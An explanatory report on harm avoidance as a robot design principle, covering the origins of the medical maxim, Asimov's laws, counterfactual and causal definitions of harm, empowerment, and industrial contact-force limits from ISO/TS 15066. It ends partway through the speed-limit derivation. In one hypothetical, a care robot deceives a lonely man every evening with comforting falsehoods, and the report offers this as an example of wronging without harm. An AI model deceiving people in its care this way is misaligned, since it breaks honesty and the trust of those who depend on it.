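# "First, do no harm" as a design principle for robots: what harm avoidance means and why it is difficult

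## Where "do no harm" comes from and what it asks of a robot

"First, do no harm" is a maxim of medical ethics. A doctor who follows it considers the injury a treatment may cause before counting on the good it may do. Engineers and philosophers have borrowed the maxim for robots, meaning machines that sense their surroundings and move through them with some independence, such as a hospital delivery cart or a home aide that helps an old man out of bed. The mass, speed and grip of these machines can injure the people around them. Even the basic requirement not to hurt those people is less definite than it sounds, partly because the medical maxim is more complicated than its wording, and partly because the rule means different things for the manufacturer, the robot's control software and whoever reviews the result.

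### The maxim in medicine

The phrase "first, do no harm" is not in the Hippocratic Oath, though many people believe it comes from there. The US National Library of Medicine, which publishes a translation of the Oath, points this out. *Designing robots that do no harm* (Hutler, Rieder and colleagues, 2023), a paper on care robots, repeats the mistake. In the Oath, the new physician does promise to do patients "no harm or injustice", but first promises to benefit them.

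Another line from the Hippocratic writings is a closer ancestor of the maxim. Aronson (2021), in *When I use a word . . . . The Precautionary Principle*, translates it as advice to aim for two outcomes, "to do good or at least to do no harm". The Greek has no "first", an observation that an editor's note to a letter by the physician LeCroy credits to the bioethicist Albert Jonsen.

The Latin version, *primum non nocere*, came later, and writers disagree about how much later. The usual account starts with Thomas Inman, who printed a version of it in 1860 and credited the seventeenth-century physician Thomas Sydenham. But the phrase is older than 1860. In *Do no harm*, an essay on his blog, Morris reports that the French surgeon Alexis Boyer used it in 1814 to warn against operating on cataracts too early. Morris also found a very similar sentence in Lactantius, a Christian author writing around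 the year 310, who said that the first thing is to do no harm and the next is to do good. Nineteenth-century doctors may have been echoing Lactantius, which is a good guess based on the similar wording.

Several of the older versions keep that second half. *Medical Maxims*, a journal note of 1874, credits the physician Chomel with the advice to avoid doing harm first and try to do good second. The doctors who quoted the short form did not mean it as a reason to stand back either. Lewis Stimson insisted in 1879 that the maxim should not turn doctors into "simple spectators"; he wanted it to push them towards better diagnosis and greater skill. Longo and Armitage (2025) write in *Primum succurrere; first hasten to help* that only a doctor who does nothing can be sure of having done no harm. Similarly, a robot that never leaves its charging dock is unlikely to harm anyone, although someone could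 still trip over it.

Modern bioethics calls the maxim nonmaleficence, the duty not to cause harm. It is one of four principles that Tom Beauchamp and James Childress set out in *Principles of Biomedical Ethics* (1979), along with respect for autonomy, beneficence and justice. Beneficence is the duty to do good, and *Empirical investigation of the ethical reasoning of physicians and molecular biologists* summarizes it as including preventing and removing harm. So pulling a child away from a stove that someone else left on falls under beneficence, even though the purpose is to avoid an injury.

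The Belmont Report, an American statement of research ethics from the same period, treated the duty not to harm as part of beneficence. According to *Why Human Subjects Research Protection Is Important*, Beauchamp and Childress separated the two because merging them obscures a distinction people make in ordinary moral talk, and because people generally consider the duty not to injure stricter. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Principle of Beneficence in Applied Ethics* describes rules of nonmaleficence as prohibitions that everyone must follow impartially and that can justify legal punishment. Rules of beneficence require positive action, leave room for partiality and rarely support punishment.

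The philosopher Bernard Gert denied that people have a general obligation to help others. He thought they have a duty to help only when it comes with a role, such as nurse or lifeguard. Most moral philosophers disagree and count helping as an obligation alongside avoiding harm. The dispute may matter less for robots than for people, since almost every robot has an assigned role.

### Asimov's First Law

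The best-known rule against harm by robots comes from fiction. In the story "Runaround" (1942), Isaac Asimov set out three laws for robots. The First Law is that "a robot may not injure a human being or, through inaction ...". The Second Law requires a robot to obey human orders unless they conflict with the First. The Third requires it to protect its own existence unless that conflicts with either of the others.

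The opening clause of the First Law requires nonmaleficence. The clause about inaction requires beneficence, because it obliges the robot to step in against harms it did not cause. Asimov said he added this clause with a satirical poem by Arthur Hugh Clough in mind, which says that one must not kill but need not try too hard to keep anyone alive.

Medical ethics treats not causing harm and preventing it as duties of different strength, but Asimov ranked them equally, above everything else. Hutler and colleagues object that this blurs the distinction between them. Asimov's ranking also removes a limit that human ethics places on the duty to help. One influential formula in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy obliges a person to help when someone risks a serious loss, when the help is necessary and likely to work, and when helping requires little sacrifice from the rescuer. The last condition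 would rarely excuse a robot, since a scratched casing matters very little compared with a broken hip. A duty to rescue copied from human ethics would therefore demand far more of a robot than of a passer-by.

### Harm, hazard and risk

Engineers who assess machinery take much of their specialized vocabulary from ISO/IEC Guide 51, which the international standards bodies give to committees drafting safety standards. The guide defines harm as injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment, and a hazard as a potential source of harm. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. The probability depends on how often people are exposed to the hazard, how likely the dangerous event is, and whether they could still get out of the way.

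A hot pan on a stove in an empty kitchen is a hazard that carries very little risk. If a robot carries the pan across a room at the height of a child's face, the hazard is the same, but a burn is more likely and would probably be more severe. Harm occurs only if the pan burns someone.

The guide defines safety as freedom from intolerable risk, which is much weaker than freedom from harm. No committee expects a moving machine to carry zero risk. The guide's definition of harm also differs from the ethicists'. It includes damage to the environment, which need not make any particular person worse off, and it excludes humiliation and loss of privacy. From here on, this report uses "harm" in the ethical sense, meaning that a person ends up worse off in body, mind, standing or means.

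The three readings of "do no harm" can lead to different judgments of the same accident. Suppose a care robot lifts a man out of bed and his upper arm breaks. If the principle is a duty on designers and sellers, the question is whether the manufacturer identified the hazard and reduced the risk. If it is a rule for the robot, the question is whether the software checked for danger during the lift and had a gentler motion available. If it concerns outcomes, the only question is whether the man is worse off than he would otherwise have been. If he had an undiagnosed bone disease, the design may have been sound and the software may have worked as intended, but the outcome reading would still count the broken arm as harm. Conversely, a manufacturer can neglect its duty and, by luck, hurt nobody.

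### A duty on the people who build and sell the robot

In September 2010 two British research funders, the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council and the Arts and Humanities Research Council, brought together a group from technology, industry, law, the arts and the social sciences to discuss robots in society. The group drafted five rules, which circulated online from 2011 until Boden, Bryson and colleagues (2017), in *Principles of robotics*, published them formally. In substance:

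1. Nobody should design a robot solely or mainly to kill or harm people, except in the interests of national security.
2. Humans are the responsible agents, and they should design and operate robots to comply with existing law and rights, including privacy.
3. Robots are products, and their makers should use design processes that assure safety and security.
4. Robots are manufactured artefacts, and nobody should design them to deceive and exploit vulnerable users.
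5. It should be possible to find out who is legally responsible for any robot.

All five principles address people. Boden and colleagues considered Asimov's laws and rejected them, partly on practical grounds. No robot could know every way a person might come to harm, or understand every order, since even people get confused by instructions. Asimov's own plots depend on loopholes in the laws. The group's main objection, which would hold even if the engineering worked, is that the laws treat robots as if they were people, when the proper subjects of any law are the humans who design and use robots. In the group's view, a robot is a tool, and a human is to blame for any damage it causes.

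On this reading, "do no harm" falls mostly under the third rule. The precedents are household appliances and children's toys, which already have safety standards and test procedures. The group also cut a phrase that would have let manufacturers or owners build self-defence into a robot, because its members did not want any robot armed to protect itself.

In 2009, Robin Murphy and David Woods proposed three laws of "responsible robotics" that combine rules for people with rules for robots. Robohub's *A round up of robotics and AI ethics* (2018) prints them beside Asimov's. Murphy and Woods's first law forbids people from deploying a robot unless the robot and the people working with it together meet the highest legal and professional standards of safety and ethics. The other two are instructions for the robot.

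Boden and colleagues are surely right about who is responsible for an injury, but their argument leaves open what the robot should do. A manufacturer who accepts all five rules still has to decide how a robot arm reacts when a hand enters its path, and that decision becomes a rule in the arm's software. The group acknowledges this in its commentary, which refers to designing robot actions to obey human laws. The practical objection to Asimov also applies to designers, who cannot list every way a person might come to harm. Safety engineers accept this limit and aim for tolerable risk.

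### A rule the robot applies while acting

Hutler and colleagues separate the ethics *of* robots, which covers how people should build and use them, from an ethics *for* robots, which covers the rules a robot should follow when no human is supervising it. They argue that an ethics for healthcare robots must include nonmaleficence. The argument has three premises:

1. Nonmaleficence binds clinicians, as the floor of acceptable conduct in their profession.
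2. Nobody may work through an autonomous robot without knowing, or reasonably believing, that it will stay within the moral, ethical and legal duties that bind the person. The authors call this the Partnership Principle.
3. Some of the tasks that a clinician might hand to a robot could seriously harm a patient.

A clinician may therefore hand over such a task only if the robot will not violate nonmaleficence, and designers must build healthcare robots to meet this condition.

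The argument depends mostly on the Partnership Principle, which the paper defends in two ways. The practical defence is that partners who follow different rules coordinate badly. The paper's example is Kant's story of the murderer at the door, in which a servant lies to the murderer that the master is out, but the master has meanwhile slipped out the back, and the murderer catches him there. This seems to support predictability more than shared morals. A nurse can work safely beside a machine whose rules differ from hers if she knows what those rules are.

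The moral defence is stronger. People should not escape a duty by delegating the task to someone or something with looser rules. If Atticus owns a self-driving car and it runs over Betty's foot, he cannot excuse himself by saying that the car follows different ethical principles from his own.

The paper does not claim that the Partnership Principle holds everywhere. Atticus has a duty not to kick Betty's toe, but when his robot vacuum cleaner bumps into it, he has arguably not failed in that duty, because the harm is so small. Later, the paper describes the bump as a passing inconvenience that does not qualify as harm. This difference matters because the bump is an exception to the principle only if it is a harm, and in that case someone has to set a threshold for how much harm counts. The paper also limits delegation: tasks with ethical complications beyond a robot's abilities should stay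 with trained professionals.

Two things about the conclusion deserve care. It concerns what the robot does, and nothing in it requires the robot to represent harm internally. An infusion pump with a mechanical stop on the dose could satisfy it. A rule inside the machine becomes necessary when designers cannot foresee the situations it will meet, which is close to what the authors mean by autonomy: carrying out tasks in new settings without complete outside control. (They contrast this with automation, the performance of a fixed task in a stable environment.)

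The robot also inherits the clinician's duty, and the content of that duty is disputed. Hutler and colleagues take the strict view that nobody may harm one person to protect many others, and that nonmaleficence counts against a risky operation to save a limb. According to Nikolic (2026) in *Beyond Primum Non Nocere*, Beauchamp and Childress treat the duty as *prima facie*, meaning that it binds unless something weightier overrides it, and ask for due care in pursuit of a proportionate good. If that is the clinician's duty, the robot needs to weigh harms against benefits, which is much harder to program than a prohibition.

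Hutler and colleagues are wary of copying human morality into machines. They consider present robots semi-autonomous and compare them to trained dogs. Parents teach children through examples and expect them to work out the general principles as they grow up, but Hutler and colleagues don't see how current robots could learn this way. Nobody expects a search-and-rescue dog to choose between a victim who is more likely to survive the day and one who would have more years to live if rescued. At most, a trainer might teach the dog a proxy, such as rescuing children before adults. A human carer may sometimes be right to challenge a patient's decision that is not fully autonomous, but Hutler and colleagues doubt that a robot should decide when to do so.

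They also doubt that robots have a better sense of what matters morally than dogs do, because dogs have evolved alongside people for millennia. They made that judgement in early 2023, and it is the part of the comparison that progress in machine learning is most likely to make outdated. The advice about proxies does not depend on that judgement. A limit on gripping force, for example, is a proxy for harm that a designer can test.

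### A standard for judging outcomes

Medicine also uses the maxim in retrospect, to judge whether a treatment harmed the patient. Taken literally, it would count accepted treatments as violations. Surgeons cut healthy tissue, and chemotherapy poisons healthy cells. Nikolic points out that tumour ablation works by destroying tissue. Doctors accept these injuries because they compare the result with the likely course of the untreated disease, and rarely with perfect health. Nikolic concludes that they are choosing among sets of harms, which he calls comparative harm management.

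The same comparison applies to a robot that catches a falling woman by the wrist and bruises her. She is worse off than if she had never stumbled, but better off than if the robot had let her fall. An outcome standard needs a baseline, the course of events to which the result is compared, and whether the robot has done harm can depend on which baseline is used.

Reducing total harm can also conflict with a rule that protects each person separately. Suppose that patients on a hospital ward suffer 20 falls a year, and that new walking-aid robots prevent eight of them but cause two others. The total drops to 14, so the robots have reduced harm overall, but they have also harmed two patients. Nikolic's defence of injurious treatment does not easily extend to those two, because it relies on the patient's consent and on the injured person normally being the one who benefits.

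## What it means to harm someone

Whether the robot harmed the falling woman when it bruised her wrist depends on what would have happened to her if the robot had not acted. Under the *counterfactual comparative account*, an action harms a person if she would have been better off without it, and benefits her if she would have been worse off without it. Hanna (2015), in *Harm*, compares her actual situation with her situation in the closest possible world where the event does not happen, roughly the one that requires the fewest other changes.

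The woman would have hit the floor without the robot, so on this account it benefited her despite the bruise. A kitchen robot that spills boiling water on its owner's hand harms him, because his hand would otherwise have been fine. The size of the harm is how much worse off the person is than he or she would have been.

### A formula for counterfactual harm

*Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) turned this account into a formula that a machine could compute. The formula needs a default action as the baseline, a utility, which is a number for how good an outcome is for the person affected, and a causal model. The causal model is a set of equations that determine the outcome from the action and the relevant facts about the person, including facts nobody can observe.

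In words, the harm is the average amount by which the person would have been better off under the default action, given what actually happened. Any alternative outcome that would have been no better counts as zero. In symbols:

$$h(a,x,y)=\sum_{y^*}P(Y_{\bar a}=y^*\mid a,x,y)\;\max\{0,\;U(\bar a,x,y^*)-U(a,x,y)\}$$

Here $a$ is the action, $x$ the circumstances, $y$ the actual outcome and $\bar a$ the default action. The sum runs over every outcome $y^*$ that the default action might have produced, and $P$ is the probability of that outcome in light of what happened. For outcomes on a continuous scale, an integral replaces the sum. Before acting, a robot doesn't know $y$, so it would average $h$ over the possible outcomes of its action.

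Richens and colleagues compare two treatments for a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the other 40%, half of whom recover anyway, so 80% survive. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills the other 20% through an allergic reaction, so 80% survive with it too.

Let survival be worth 1 and death 0, and let the baseline be no treatment. The expected harm is then the probability that a patient dies after treatment and would have lived without it. Treatment 1 never makes anyone worse, so its expected harm is 0. On treatment 2, the allergic 20% die, and half of them would have recovered on their own, so the expected harm is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1, or 10%.

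Benefit works the same way in the other direction. Treatment 1 saves 30% of patients, and treatment 2 saves 40% but kills 10% who would have lived. Richens and colleagues prove that expected benefit minus expected harm always equals the gain in expected utility over the default, which here is 0.3 for both treatments. An agent that maximises survival therefore has no reason to prefer either one, although doctors, according to the paper, systematically favour the first. (The paper builds that preference into an agent's goals by subtracting a penalty for harm from its utility.)

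The case of the walking-aid robots on the hospital ward has the same structure. They prevent eight falls a year and cause two. A model that prevented six and caused none would leave the ward with the same number of falls.

Multiplying 0.5 by 0.2 is valid only if the allergy is independent of whether a patient would recover untreated. Treatment 2 would harm nobody if all the allergic patients would have died without it, and 20% of patients if they would all have recovered. Survival rates are the same in every case, and no trial can observe the same patient both treated and untreated. So a robot can't learn counterfactual harm from outcome statistics alone. Without a causal model, it can only put upper and lower bounds on the harm.

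Richens and colleagues also prove a more general limit on goals that score only actions and their outcomes. If a person cares to some degree about outcomes and at least three actions are available, then for any such goal, some change in how actions lead to outcomes will make the goal favour a needlessly harmful action, even after retraining. The proof shows that such a change exists, but how often a robot in a kitchen or a hospital would meet one is an empirical question.

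### The choice of baseline

Richens and colleagues leave the default action for the user to choose. With their model of the two treatments, including the independence assumption, the share of patients harmed works out as follows:

| What the doctor does | Compared with no treatment | Compared with treatment 1 | Compared with treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 0% | 30% | 40% |
| Treatment 1 | 0% | 0% | 16% |
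| Treatment 2 | 10% | 16% | 0% |

The facts about the patients are the same in every column. Suppose clinical guidelines require treatment 1 and a doctor does nothing. The natural comparison is with treatment 1, and her neglect harms 30% of such patients. If a bystander with no duty of care does nothing, the natural comparison is with no treatment, so he fails to benefit the patients but harms none of them. In both cases, a prior judgement about what the person owed the patient determines the baseline used in the formula.

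*A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) criticizes the zeros on the diagonal with the example of a doctor who prescribes the recommended drug to a patient, who then has a rare and terrible reaction. If the default is to follow the guidelines, the doctor took the default action, so the formula gives zero harm, which is plainly wrong. Richens and colleagues reply that the default is only a baseline for comparison, and that anyone who wants to know what the drug did to this patient should use no drug as the baseline instead. That seems right, but it means that one person may need several baselines for a single event.

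A robot's action could plausibly be compared with at least three baselines: doing nothing, usual practice, and what a competent human would have done. A care robot was lifting the man with undiagnosed bone disease out of bed when his arm broke. His arm would be intact if the robot had left him there, so the lift harmed him compared with doing nothing. If the ward usually uses a sling hoist, which would have spread the load and spared the arm, the lift also harmed him compared with usual practice. But if a competent nurse lifting him by hand would have broken the same bone, the robot left him no worse off than a competent human would have.

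The human baseline can also count against a machine that is better than people on average. Beckers and colleagues describe a system that reads brain scans more accurately than doctors but misses one patient's operable tumour, which a human would probably have caught, and the patient dies. The family compares the death with the likely outcome of a human diagnosis, while the hospital argues that using the system was the best policy and that only outcomes under that policy are relevant.

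The baseline also cannot simply be whatever the robot would have done instead. Johansson and Risberg's *A Simple Analysis of Harm* gives the example of the Joker, who sprays tear gas in one of Batman's eyes. If he had not done this, he would have sprayed both eyes, although he could have left Batman alone. Taken literally, the counterfactual account implies that he did Batman no harm. It would also imply that a robot does no harm when it grips someone's arm too hard, if its software would otherwise have chosen an even rougher grip. Setting the baseline at "no spraying" or "no contact" avoids these conclusions.

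If a manufacturer judges harm only by comparing the robot with an idle one, a missed fall alarm never counts as harm, because an idle robot would not have raised the alarm either. An idle robot can also be unsafe. Comparing only with a human carer lets the manufacturer excuse any injury that the carer would also have caused. It is probably best to judge the robot's failures to help against its assigned task, and the injuries it inflicts against the person's condition before contact.

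### When a second cause would have done the same

Some cases are harder to reconcile with the counterfactual account. Beckers and colleagues describe a military drone that has to decide whether to bomb a suspected enemy camp. A rebel camp and a refugee camp lie close together, and the rebels are about to attack and kill all the refugees. The drone bombs the refugees by mistake. They would have died in the rebel attack anyway, so on the counterfactual account the drone did not harm them. Philosophers call this preemption, where one cause acts before another that would have produced the same result.

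The account can also be too broad. If a man considers giving his friend a set of golf clubs but keeps them, the friend is worse off than if he had received them, yet hardly anyone would say the man harmed him.

Beckers and colleagues propose a definition that is meant to handle both problems. An action harms a person when two conditions hold:

1. The person's outcome is worse than a *default utility*, a level of well-being that serves as the threshold for harm in that situation.
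2. The action, rather than some alternative, caused this outcome rather than a better one.

In *Harm and Causation* (2015), Northcott had already analysed harming someone as causing them to be worse off. Beckers and colleagues add the default utility and Halpern's earlier formal test of causation. The ordinary test is whether the outcome would have been different *but for* the action. Halpern's test also allows some other facts to be held as they actually were when considering a different action.

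In the drone case, the rebels killed nobody in the refugee camp because the bomb came first. If we hold that fact fixed but remove the bomb, the refugees live, so the bomb caused their deaths. If the default utility is the utility of being alive, both conditions for harm hold, and the drone harmed the refugees.

The golf clubs example doesn't meet the first condition, because the friend had no reason to expect any clubs. Beckers and colleagues note that the verdict would change if he were a professional's caddie who had received new clubs at the start of every season. Similarly, they say that not tipping harms a waiter in the United States, where his income depends on tips, but not in European countries where nobody expects one.

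### The car and the fence

In the paper's main example, an automated car on a highway detects a stationary car ahead that it would hit in 8 seconds. The manufacturer's standard gives a driver 10 seconds to take over, so the system does not alert the driver, Bob. Instead, it steers into the safety fence and injures him. Hitting the stationary car would have injured him much more severely.

Beckers and colleagues give Bob a utility of 1 if he is uninjured, 0.5 if he hits the fence and 0 if he hits the car. If the baseline is going straight ahead, the system benefited him by 0.5 on the counterfactual account.

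The causal definition gives a different answer. Bob did not in fact hit the stationary car, and if we hold that fixed and remove the turn into the fence, he is uninjured. Hitting the fence therefore caused a utility of 0.5 rather than 1, and if the default utility is 1, the system harmed him. The companion paper, *Quantifying Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022), measures harm as the gap between the actual utility and that of either the default or the better alternative, whichever is lower. For Bob that gap is 0.5.

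The middle step is counterintuitive at first, because only the fence kept Bob from hitting the other car. To accommodate people who think he was not harmed, Beckers and colleagues define *strict harm*, which adds a third condition that the alternative action must not have led to a worse outcome. Going straight ahead would have been worse, so the system harmed Bob but did not strictly harm him. The manufacturer can admit the harm and argue that it was justified.

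Bob disagrees. He says that if the car had alerted him, he would have swerved into the oncoming lane and back again without a scratch. If alerting Bob is included in the car's options, and he is as good a driver as he thinks, then the car strictly harmed him. We can't tell from the definition whether Bob is right, but we can see from it that the dispute is about which actions were available to the car.

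A robot's manufacturer writes that list, so leaving an option out of the software also removes a comparison that might have shown strict harm. A fair review would have to include options that a competent designer could have built in. The choice of comparison also matters for the bruised wrist. Beckers and colleagues discuss a rescuer who pulls a drowning woman out of a river and breaks her arm. Their verdict depends on whether they treat a gentler rescue as possible, and whether they take the default to be coming out unhurt or just surviving.

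Richens and colleagues deal with preemption differently, by keeping the simple comparison but allowing the user to leave out some causal paths, such as the action's effect on what other people do. They use two stories to show why this is needed. In one, a thief takes $1 from Bob, which stops a second thief from taking $2. In the other, a woman shoots a captive to spare him death by torture. The causal structure is identical, but the thief seems to harm Bob and the shooter does not seem to harm the captive. Richens and colleagues conclude that direct harm and total harm are separate quantities, and that people have a different one in mind in each story.

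This method gives the fence example a direct harm of 0.5 and a total harm of zero, which matches "harm but not strict harm" under the rival definition. Beckers and colleagues object that Richens and colleagues give no principled rule for choosing the paths. The objection is fair, but choosing a default utility takes the same kind of judgement.

The causal definition also finds harm where there seems to be none. In a counterexample by Richens and colleagues, an officer decides not to swim out to a drowning soldier. One enemy sharpshooter would have shot the soldier if the officer had attempted a rescue, and a second shoots him because the officer does not. The soldier would have died either way. But the test holds fixed the fact that the first sharpshooter did not fire. Under that condition, the soldier would have lived if the officer had attempted a rescue, so by this definition the officer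 harmed him.

The two definitions disagree even about the medical example. With a cure as the default utility, Beckers and colleagues find that treatment 2 harms 20% of patients and treatment 1 harms 16%. Treatment 2 harms all 20% of the patients it kills, including those who would have died of the disease later. Treatment 1 harms 16% because 20% of patients die after it, and four in five of them would have survived treatment 2 (0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16).

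Richens and colleagues reply that this compares each patient's treatment with the best possible one for that patient. Doctors normally describe a drug's harms relative to a placebo, and call a weaker drug less effective rather than harmful. The higher standard makes sense for a doctor who can test for the allergy first, or for a robot whose sensors could have detected the better option.

Beckers and colleagues object that, under the placebo baseline, a hospital that treated nobody would harm nobody, and so would do better than one that used treatment 2. That follows only if the hospital minimises harm and ignores benefit, which Richens and colleagues do not recommend. But the objection does apply to anyone who takes "first, do no harm" literally, because a robot could then follow the principle best by doing nothing.

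Deciding whether an action caused harm in Halpern's sense can also take time that grows exponentially with the number of variables. Beckers and colleagues expect real cases to involve only a few variables with a few possible values each. That is plausible for an accident inquiry but less so for a robot arm that chooses among a continuous range of speeds and forces many times a second, where the simpler formula has the advantage.

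### Whether to give up the notion

The philosopher Ben Bradley concluded from the failures of the existing definitions that the notion of harm is itself the problem. According to de Villiers-Botha (2017), in *Harm*, Bradley considers the counterfactual account the most plausible one available, but fatally flawed because of preemption and cases like the golf clubs. He calls harm "a Frankensteinian jumble" and wants to replace it with better-behaved notions. Johansson and Risberg quote him as saying that the concept should "go the way of phlogiston", the substance chemists once thought burning released.

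Beckers and colleagues reply that Bradley's two most serious problems can be solved. Preemption was already a problem for theories of causation, and they argue that the solution used there also works for harm. The default utility distinguishes harming from failing to benefit. People still disagree about some cases, such as whether a doctor harms a patient in great pain by ending his life. Beckers and colleagues attribute these disagreements to different defaults and count this explanation as an advantage of their definition.

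The reply is only partly convincing. A definition with an adjustable threshold can match almost any verdict if the user sets the threshold after deciding the verdict. Rabenberg (2015), in *Harm*, notes that Bradley's requirements for a theory of harm include fitting the data, but a theory that can fit any data gives little guidance in a new case. Still, the definition requires the user to state the threshold, which is useful in a dispute between a manufacturer and an injured person.

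Johansson and Risberg agree that the counterfactual and causal accounts of harm probably both fail, but they still want to keep the concept. They propose that to harm someone is to affect her well-being adversely. They don't analyze "adversely affect" further because they think people already understand it well enough. Even if people do, a programmer could not implement the definition as it stands.

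Bradley's advice has some appeal for engineers, since a robot can obey a limit on gripping force without any theory of harm. Whoever sets the limit still has to decide which effects on people matter, and whether the robot may exceed the limit to stop someone from falling down the stairs. The second decision again raises the counterfactual question of what would happen if the robot kept to the limit.

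### Protecting a person's options

Salge and Polani (2017), in *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics*, try to avoid relying on the concept of harm. They argue that a robot perceives the world so differently from a human that even a concept as common as harm is hard to convey to it, and that people argue in court about what counts as harm. They suggest that a robot could instead use *empowerment*, a measure of how much an agent's actions can influence what it later perceives. To protect a person, the robot would try to keep that person's empowerment high.

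Formally, empowerment is a channel capacity, a quantity from information theory:

$$E=\max_{p(a)} I(A;S)$$

Here $A$ is a sequence of actions over some period, and $S$ is what the agent senses afterwards. $I(A;S)$ is the information $S$ carries about $A$, and the maximum is taken over all ways of choosing actions. If every action has one definite result, $E$ is the base-2 logarithm of the number of results the agent can tell apart. A woman who could get to eight distinguishable places in the next minute has an empowerment of 3 bits. Her empowerment falls to 1 bit if a robot parks across her doorway and leaves her only two places, and to zero if the robot kills her.

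The measure requires no list of injuries and no understanding of language. It covers a lot of what people fear from robots, because death, a broken leg and being locked in a room all reduce what a person can do. A robot can estimate this reduction by predicting only the short-term results of actions.

Pain is harder to capture with empowerment. Suppose a robot helping a woman out of a chair can hold her forearm either gently or hard enough to hurt for ten seconds without leaving a mark. Either way, she ends up standing and able to do exactly the same things, so her empowerment afterwards is the same and the measure gives the robot no reason to choose the gentle grip. She feels the pain, but empowerment depends only on how far her actions control what she senses, regardless of whether it is pleasant. If she could ease the pain by shifting her arm, her empowerment might even rise, because that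 would add a result she can tell apart from the others. Severe pain would probably lower it, because it stops people from moving and thinking freely.

Empowerment can also fall when there is little or no harm. A parent who locks the bleach away takes an option from a toddler, and an anaesthetist takes nearly every option from a patient for an hour. A longer time horizon would fix the second case, since the patient wakes up with more options than before, but it would not obviously fix the first. Salge and Polani do not claim that empowerment is a complete account of ethical behaviour, and it seems better suited as a backstop against death, disability and confinement. The counterfactual formula can easily include brief pain, as long as someone has included pain in the utility function.

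### Harming and wronging

Harming someone is different from wronging them, which means violating a duty to them. The two often go together, but a doctor who correctly prescribes a drug that sets off a very rare reaction harms the patient without wronging them.

An act can also wrong someone without harming them. Suppose a care robot falsely tells a lonely man every evening that his daughter phoned while he was asleep. The news cheers him up, and he never finds out that it is untrue. He may be no worse off than if he had heard the truth, and perhaps he is better off, but the lie still wrongs him. A robot that secretly gives a patient a drug she has refused also wrongs her, even if the drug cures her. Boden and colleagues treat robots as tools, so on their view the complaint in both cases is against the people who built or deployed the robot.

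This distinction does not seem to rescue the counterfactual account from preemption. A defender of the account could say that the people who sent the drone wronged the refugees without making them worse off, and that we mistake this wrong for harm. But in an example of Bradley's, which Beckers and colleagues discuss, Batman dies of a heart attack a millisecond before he is hit by a flaming cannonball that would have killed him anyway. The heart attack still seems to have harmed him, even though nobody wronged him by causing it.

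A robot can therefore pass every test of whether people end up worse off and still deceive the old man each evening. Designers who want to prevent this need a separate rule against deception, one that applies even when the lie benefits him.

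## Bodily injury: pain, force and contact limits

"Do not hurt anyone" is too vague an instruction for a robot arm, so its designers have to specify how hard it may press on a person and how fast it may move near one. In industry they usually start with a *contact limit*, the highest force or pressure that a robot may exert on a given part of the body, and calculate the permitted speed from it. *Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2026) describes this as a functional view of safety, in which a robot is safe if it keeps the risk acceptable by staying within limits on quantities such as force, speed and energy.

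The force limits below are in newtons (N). A one-litre bottle of water weighs about 10 N. Pressure is force divided by the area it acts on, given here in newtons per square centimetre (N/cm²).

### A blow and a clamp

The best-known contact limits are in ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 specification from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) for collaborative robots. These are industrial robots that work next to people without a fence.

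The specification separates two kinds of contact. In a *transient* contact, the arm hits a hand or a shoulder, the body part moves away, and the force peaks and drops within a fraction of a second. Roberta Nelson Shea of the manufacturer Universal Robots, who introduced the specification at a safety conference in 2016, compared this to a bump or a knock, according to Control Design's *Robots allowed contact with humans under new collaborative specification*. In a *quasi-static* contact, the arm clamps the body part against a table or a wall, and the force lasts until the arm backs off. People tolerate more force in a transient contact, and for most of the body the specification allows twice as much as in a quasi-static one.

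The limit also depends on the part of the body. The permitted clamping force is 220 N for the thigh, 140 N for the hand, 110 N for the abdomen and 65 N for the face. The robot must also stay within pressure limits for 29 points on the body, because a small, angular surface can hurt at a force that a wide, padded one would spread out.

In 2025 these rules moved from a 2016 specification, ISO/TS 15066, into ISO 10218, the main safety standard for industrial robots (Control Design, *ISO 10218 update makes functional-safety requirements more explicit*). The standard's second part, for companies that install robots, has a separate clause on contact between operators and moving parts (contents list of the British edition, BSI, *Robotics*, 2025). According to InMotion's *Cobot Safety*, a trade guide, the numerical limits stayed the same, but installers who rely on limited force for safety now have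 to test for compliance, whereas the 2016 specification was only guidance. Machine Design's *Warning! Explicit Content* says ISO/TS 15066 should eventually become a standard of its own.

### The pain study at Mainz

The pressure limits come from a study at the University of Mainz, reported in *Kollaborierende Roboter* (Muttray, Melia and colleagues, 2014). The study tested 100 healthy adults aged 18 to 66, of whom 57 were men and 40 worked in the metal industry. Germany's statutory accident insurers, the DGUV, funded it.

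Each subject sat or stood in a frame, with vacuum cushions to hold the tested body part still. A machine then pressed a plunger against one of 29 points, from the forehead to the calf. According to DGUV's *Pain threshold map*, the plunger was 14 mm square with rounded edges, and the force rose steadily by 2 to 5 N per second. The subject pushed a button when the feeling of pressure turned into pain. A film on the plunger recorded how the pressure spread over its surface. The researchers went through all the points three times.

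The median pain threshold was 15 N at the chewing muscle on the side of the jaw and 58 N at the pad of the index finger on the weaker hand. Thresholds varied widely between people, with the middle 80% of subjects ranging from 9 to 26 N on the jaw and from 35 to 102 N on the finger. Men and metalworkers had higher thresholds, while age made little difference.

The standards committee had to choose one limit for each point, and for pressure it chose the 75th percentile of the recorded thresholds. About three quarters of the subjects had therefore already reported pain by the time the pressure reached the limit. *ISO/TS 15066 Explained*, from the trade association A3, describes the specification's aim differently, saying that incidental contact shall not result in pain or injury. The chosen percentile probably prevents injury in healthy adults, but it does not prevent pain in most of them.

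### From a force limit to a speed limit

The arm's speed has to be limited before it hits someone, so the designer needs to know how fast it can move without exceeding the force limit in a collision. ISO/TS 15066 provides a simple model for calculating this speed, in which the robot and the body part are two masses and the tissue between them is a spring.

When two objects collide, only the energy of their motion relative to each other can go into squeezing the tissue. That energy is ½μv², where $v$ is their relative speed and $\mu$ is the *reduced mass* of the pair. A spring of stiffness $k$ that takes a force $F$ shortens by $F/k$ and absorbs an energy of $F^2/2k$. If the tissue absorbs all the energy of the blow, the two quantities are equal, which gives the speed limit:

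$$\tfrac12\mu v^2=\frac{F^2}{2k}\;\;\Rightarrow\;\; v=\frac{F}{\sqrt{\mu k}},\qquad \mu=\frac{1}{1/m_{\text{human}}+1/m_{\text{robot}}}$$

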